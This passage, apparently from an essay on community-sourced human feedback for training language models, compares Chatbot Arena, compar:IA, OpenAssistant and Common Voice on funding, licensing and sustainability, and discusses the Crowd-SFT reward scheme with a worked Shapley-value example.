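Arena's explanation is reasonable, and it shows a problem with offering contributors access as a reward. People come for the strongest models, so the site has to show those models often, and the companies that make them receive most of the prompts. A site that shared its traffic equally would supply more data to small developers but might attract fewer visitors. Under its newest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena can still give conversation data to companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those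 models.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all the data. That would end the inequality, but somebody would first have to remove personal details from hundreds of millions of conversations. It would also give away data that a company with investors has reason to keep.

The site's visitors have little say in this, though Arena discloses that it may put their conversations in public datasets and private evaluations with model companies. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, repeat a warning about "participation-washing", in which an organisation appears inclusive while using cheap or free annotation labour and giving people no real influence over the system. The warning seems too harsh for visitors who wanted a free answer and got one, but it fits better when people vote because they believe they are contributing to open research,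 as many early voters may have done.

### What a public budget buys

compar:IA began with free computing credits from five companies, including Google and Microsoft. Its team found this good for building a prototype quickly but unsuitable for a lasting service, and the project now buys its models' replies with public money. OpenAssistant never got beyond donated computing power.

Replies are probably not the main expense. Suppose each of compar:IA's 600,000 prompts led to two replies of 1,000 tokens, at an average price of \$10 per million tokens. The total would be \$12,000 over 16 months, or somewhat more with the cost of reading the prompts. One full-time engineer would cost several times that. (Both the length and the price are guesses, and the project doesn't give its budget.)

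The rest of the money pays for work that OpenAssistant's founders had to fit around their jobs. Staff at compar:IA rebuilt the site to handle more traffic. They run a filter that removes conversations containing personal information, about 5% of the total, and manually take down the ones it misses. They update a leaderboard every week and designed a workshop for teachers and librarians, which over 1,400 people have signed up to lead. The workshops are a steadier way of finding newcomers than YouTube, which Kilcher's project depended on.

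Students could soon supply most of the data. Pix, a French online service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026. If each typed only two prompts, they would produce five times as many as the site had collected by February. A student whose teacher sets the exercise isn't volunteering in the way OpenAssistant's contributors were, though Termignon and colleagues regard the data as spontaneous because nobody gets a reward. The site collects no ages or occupations, so a developer couldn't separate the students' votes from everyone else's.

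Public funding doesn't guarantee that the data can be used for training either. compar:IA publishes its data under the French state's open licence, but some companies forbid training on their models' replies, and those replies are available only for analysis and evaluation. The prompts aren't affected. Of the 104 models on the site in February 2026, 29 were proprietary. If the site paired models at random, 48% of the pairs would include at least one proprietary reply. Some of the open models have restrictions too, so perhaps half the votes are of doubtful use for training.

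It is also unclear how much anyone has built with the data. By early 2026, 778 people had requested access through Hugging Face. The team surveyed them and got 25 answers, eight from people who had used the data mainly to train models.

Mozilla has backed Common Voice from the start. Its researchers reported in 2020 that more than 50,000 people had given about 2,500 hours of speech, an average of about three minutes each. When Mozilla wound down DeepSpeech, its own speech recogniser, its nonprofit foundation continued Common Voice. A volunteer project might easily have closed after losing its main user, but an organisation with salaried staff could decide that the recordings were worth collecting for other people.

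Institutions have their own priorities, however. Staff and money made Arena enormous, but its promises about data weakened in the same period. A ministry can lose interest or have its budget cut. With paid staff, though, fixing the website is reliably part of somebody's job, even when nobody feels enthusiastic about it.

### Proposals, and how little anyone has tested them

*The future of open human feedback* (2025), by Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, sets out the most developed plan for a lasting alternative to companies' private data. It borrows from Wikipedia-style peer production, open-source software and citizen science. Its central proposal is a loop in which people use a specialised model that suits their needs, their feedback improves it, and the improvement gives them a reason to continue. All the feedback also goes into a shared pool that any developer can use.

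A group of vets, for instance, might use a model trained for veterinary questions and correct it when it gets a dose wrong. The next month's version would make fewer such mistakes, so the vets would benefit directly from their corrections. OpenAssistant's volunteers had to wait months for a model, and each had little influence on it.

Termignon and colleagues present compar:IA as in line with this proposal, and it does show that a public body can collect feedback and publish it. But visitors vote on models that other organisations built, and compar:IA has no model of its own that learns from their votes. So the part of the proposal meant to keep people coming back, a model that improves with their feedback, hasn't been tested at any scale.

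*Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu et al., 2025) proposes a way to divide rewards fairly. In each round, users split into groups, and each group fine-tunes its own copy of a model. The copy closest to a target chosen by an expert becomes the starting point for the next round. With three groups, members of the best group get three points each, members of the second get two, and members of the last get one.

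To check whether the points are fair, the researchers compare them with Shapley values, a standard measure from game theory. A person's Shapley value is the average improvement they bring when they join, over every order in which the participants could have joined:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{those before } i,\ \text{plus } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\big],$$

where $v$ measures how good a result a given set of people achieves. Suppose Ana alone would improve a model by 4 units, Ben alone by 2, and the two together by 5. If Ana joins first, she adds 4 and Ben adds 1. If Ben joins first, he adds 2 and Ana adds 3. Their Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5, which sum to the 5 they achieved together. Working this out exactly for a large crowd takes far too much computation, which is why a simple points rule that gives similar answers would be useful.

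No people took part in the tests. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on Reddit comments that people had already labelled by emotion. For the three emotions they report in detail, picking the best of three copies in each round brought the model's output 5% to 55% closer to the target than ordinary fine-tuning did. In the points experiment, each "user" was a set of film preferences from a public dataset, and the "model" was a point, rather than a language model, that moved towards the average taste of the winning group.

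The points matched the Shapley values less closely as the number of simulated users rose from 10 to 100. This is expected when people earn points only through a group, because each member of a large group has little effect on its result. OpenAssistant had 13,500 contributors, far more than were simulated. With three groups, the system also discards two groups' changes in every round, and a simulation of this kind can't show how volunteers would react. A volunteer who spent an evening on replies that the system discarded might not come back, regardless of their points.

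Sotiropoulos and colleagues test whether points can measure contributions, and leave trials with people, and with users who cheat, to future work. Their experiments can't show whether anyone would contribute more for such points, a question the reward experiments on Wikipedia and GitHub did address.

### Does data from use last better than a gift?

Arena has run for over three and a half years and compar:IA for two, while OpenAssistant closed within one. Arena's longer run could be taken to mean that organisers should offer contributors something useful instead of asking them to donate their work.

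An immediate benefit to contributors was neither necessary nor sufficient for a collection to last. Common Voice, which had paid staff, has outlasted all the others even though it offers contributors nothing they can use right away. OpenAssistant, which had no paid staff, also offered a free chatbot from April 2023. The chatbot attracted plenty of users but closed along with the rest of the project.

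Money and staff therefore explain these cases better than the type of exchange does. The small size of each task may matter about as much, since reading a sentence aloud, like voting, takes seconds, and someone can do it well the first time. But comparing half a dozen projects can't separate these causes, because the projects also differ in subject, language, publicity and date, and the comparison leaves out projects that closed early and unnoticed. A fairer test would randomly assign visitors to the same site to see either an invitation to write a reply for an open dataset or an invitation to vote on the answers they had just received.

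Arena's preference data becomes less useful as models change. A vote from July 2023 compares two models that hardly anyone uses now, so it isn't on-policy for a new one. Prompts go out of date more slowly. Singh and colleagues found that English fell from over 80% of Arena's prompts to nearly half between April 2023 and January 2025, and that only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. Arena has the advantage of continually collecting new votes. If it closed, its preference data would lose much of its training value within a couple of years, while a good reply in Zulu would keep its value until models wrote Zulu well.

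Voting also can't produce anything better than the replies on the screen. Arena lets visitors reject both, but from that a developer learns only that something is wrong, not what a good answer would look like. This matters most in languages that models handle badly, where both replies may be clumsy and somebody has to write a better one. Visitors are also harder to attract in those languages, because they get poor replies in return for taking part. Even for Danish, which models write fairly well, compar:IA had 1,240 prompts by February 2026, a few months after its team began adapting the site to other languages. The target for each new language is in the tens of thousands.
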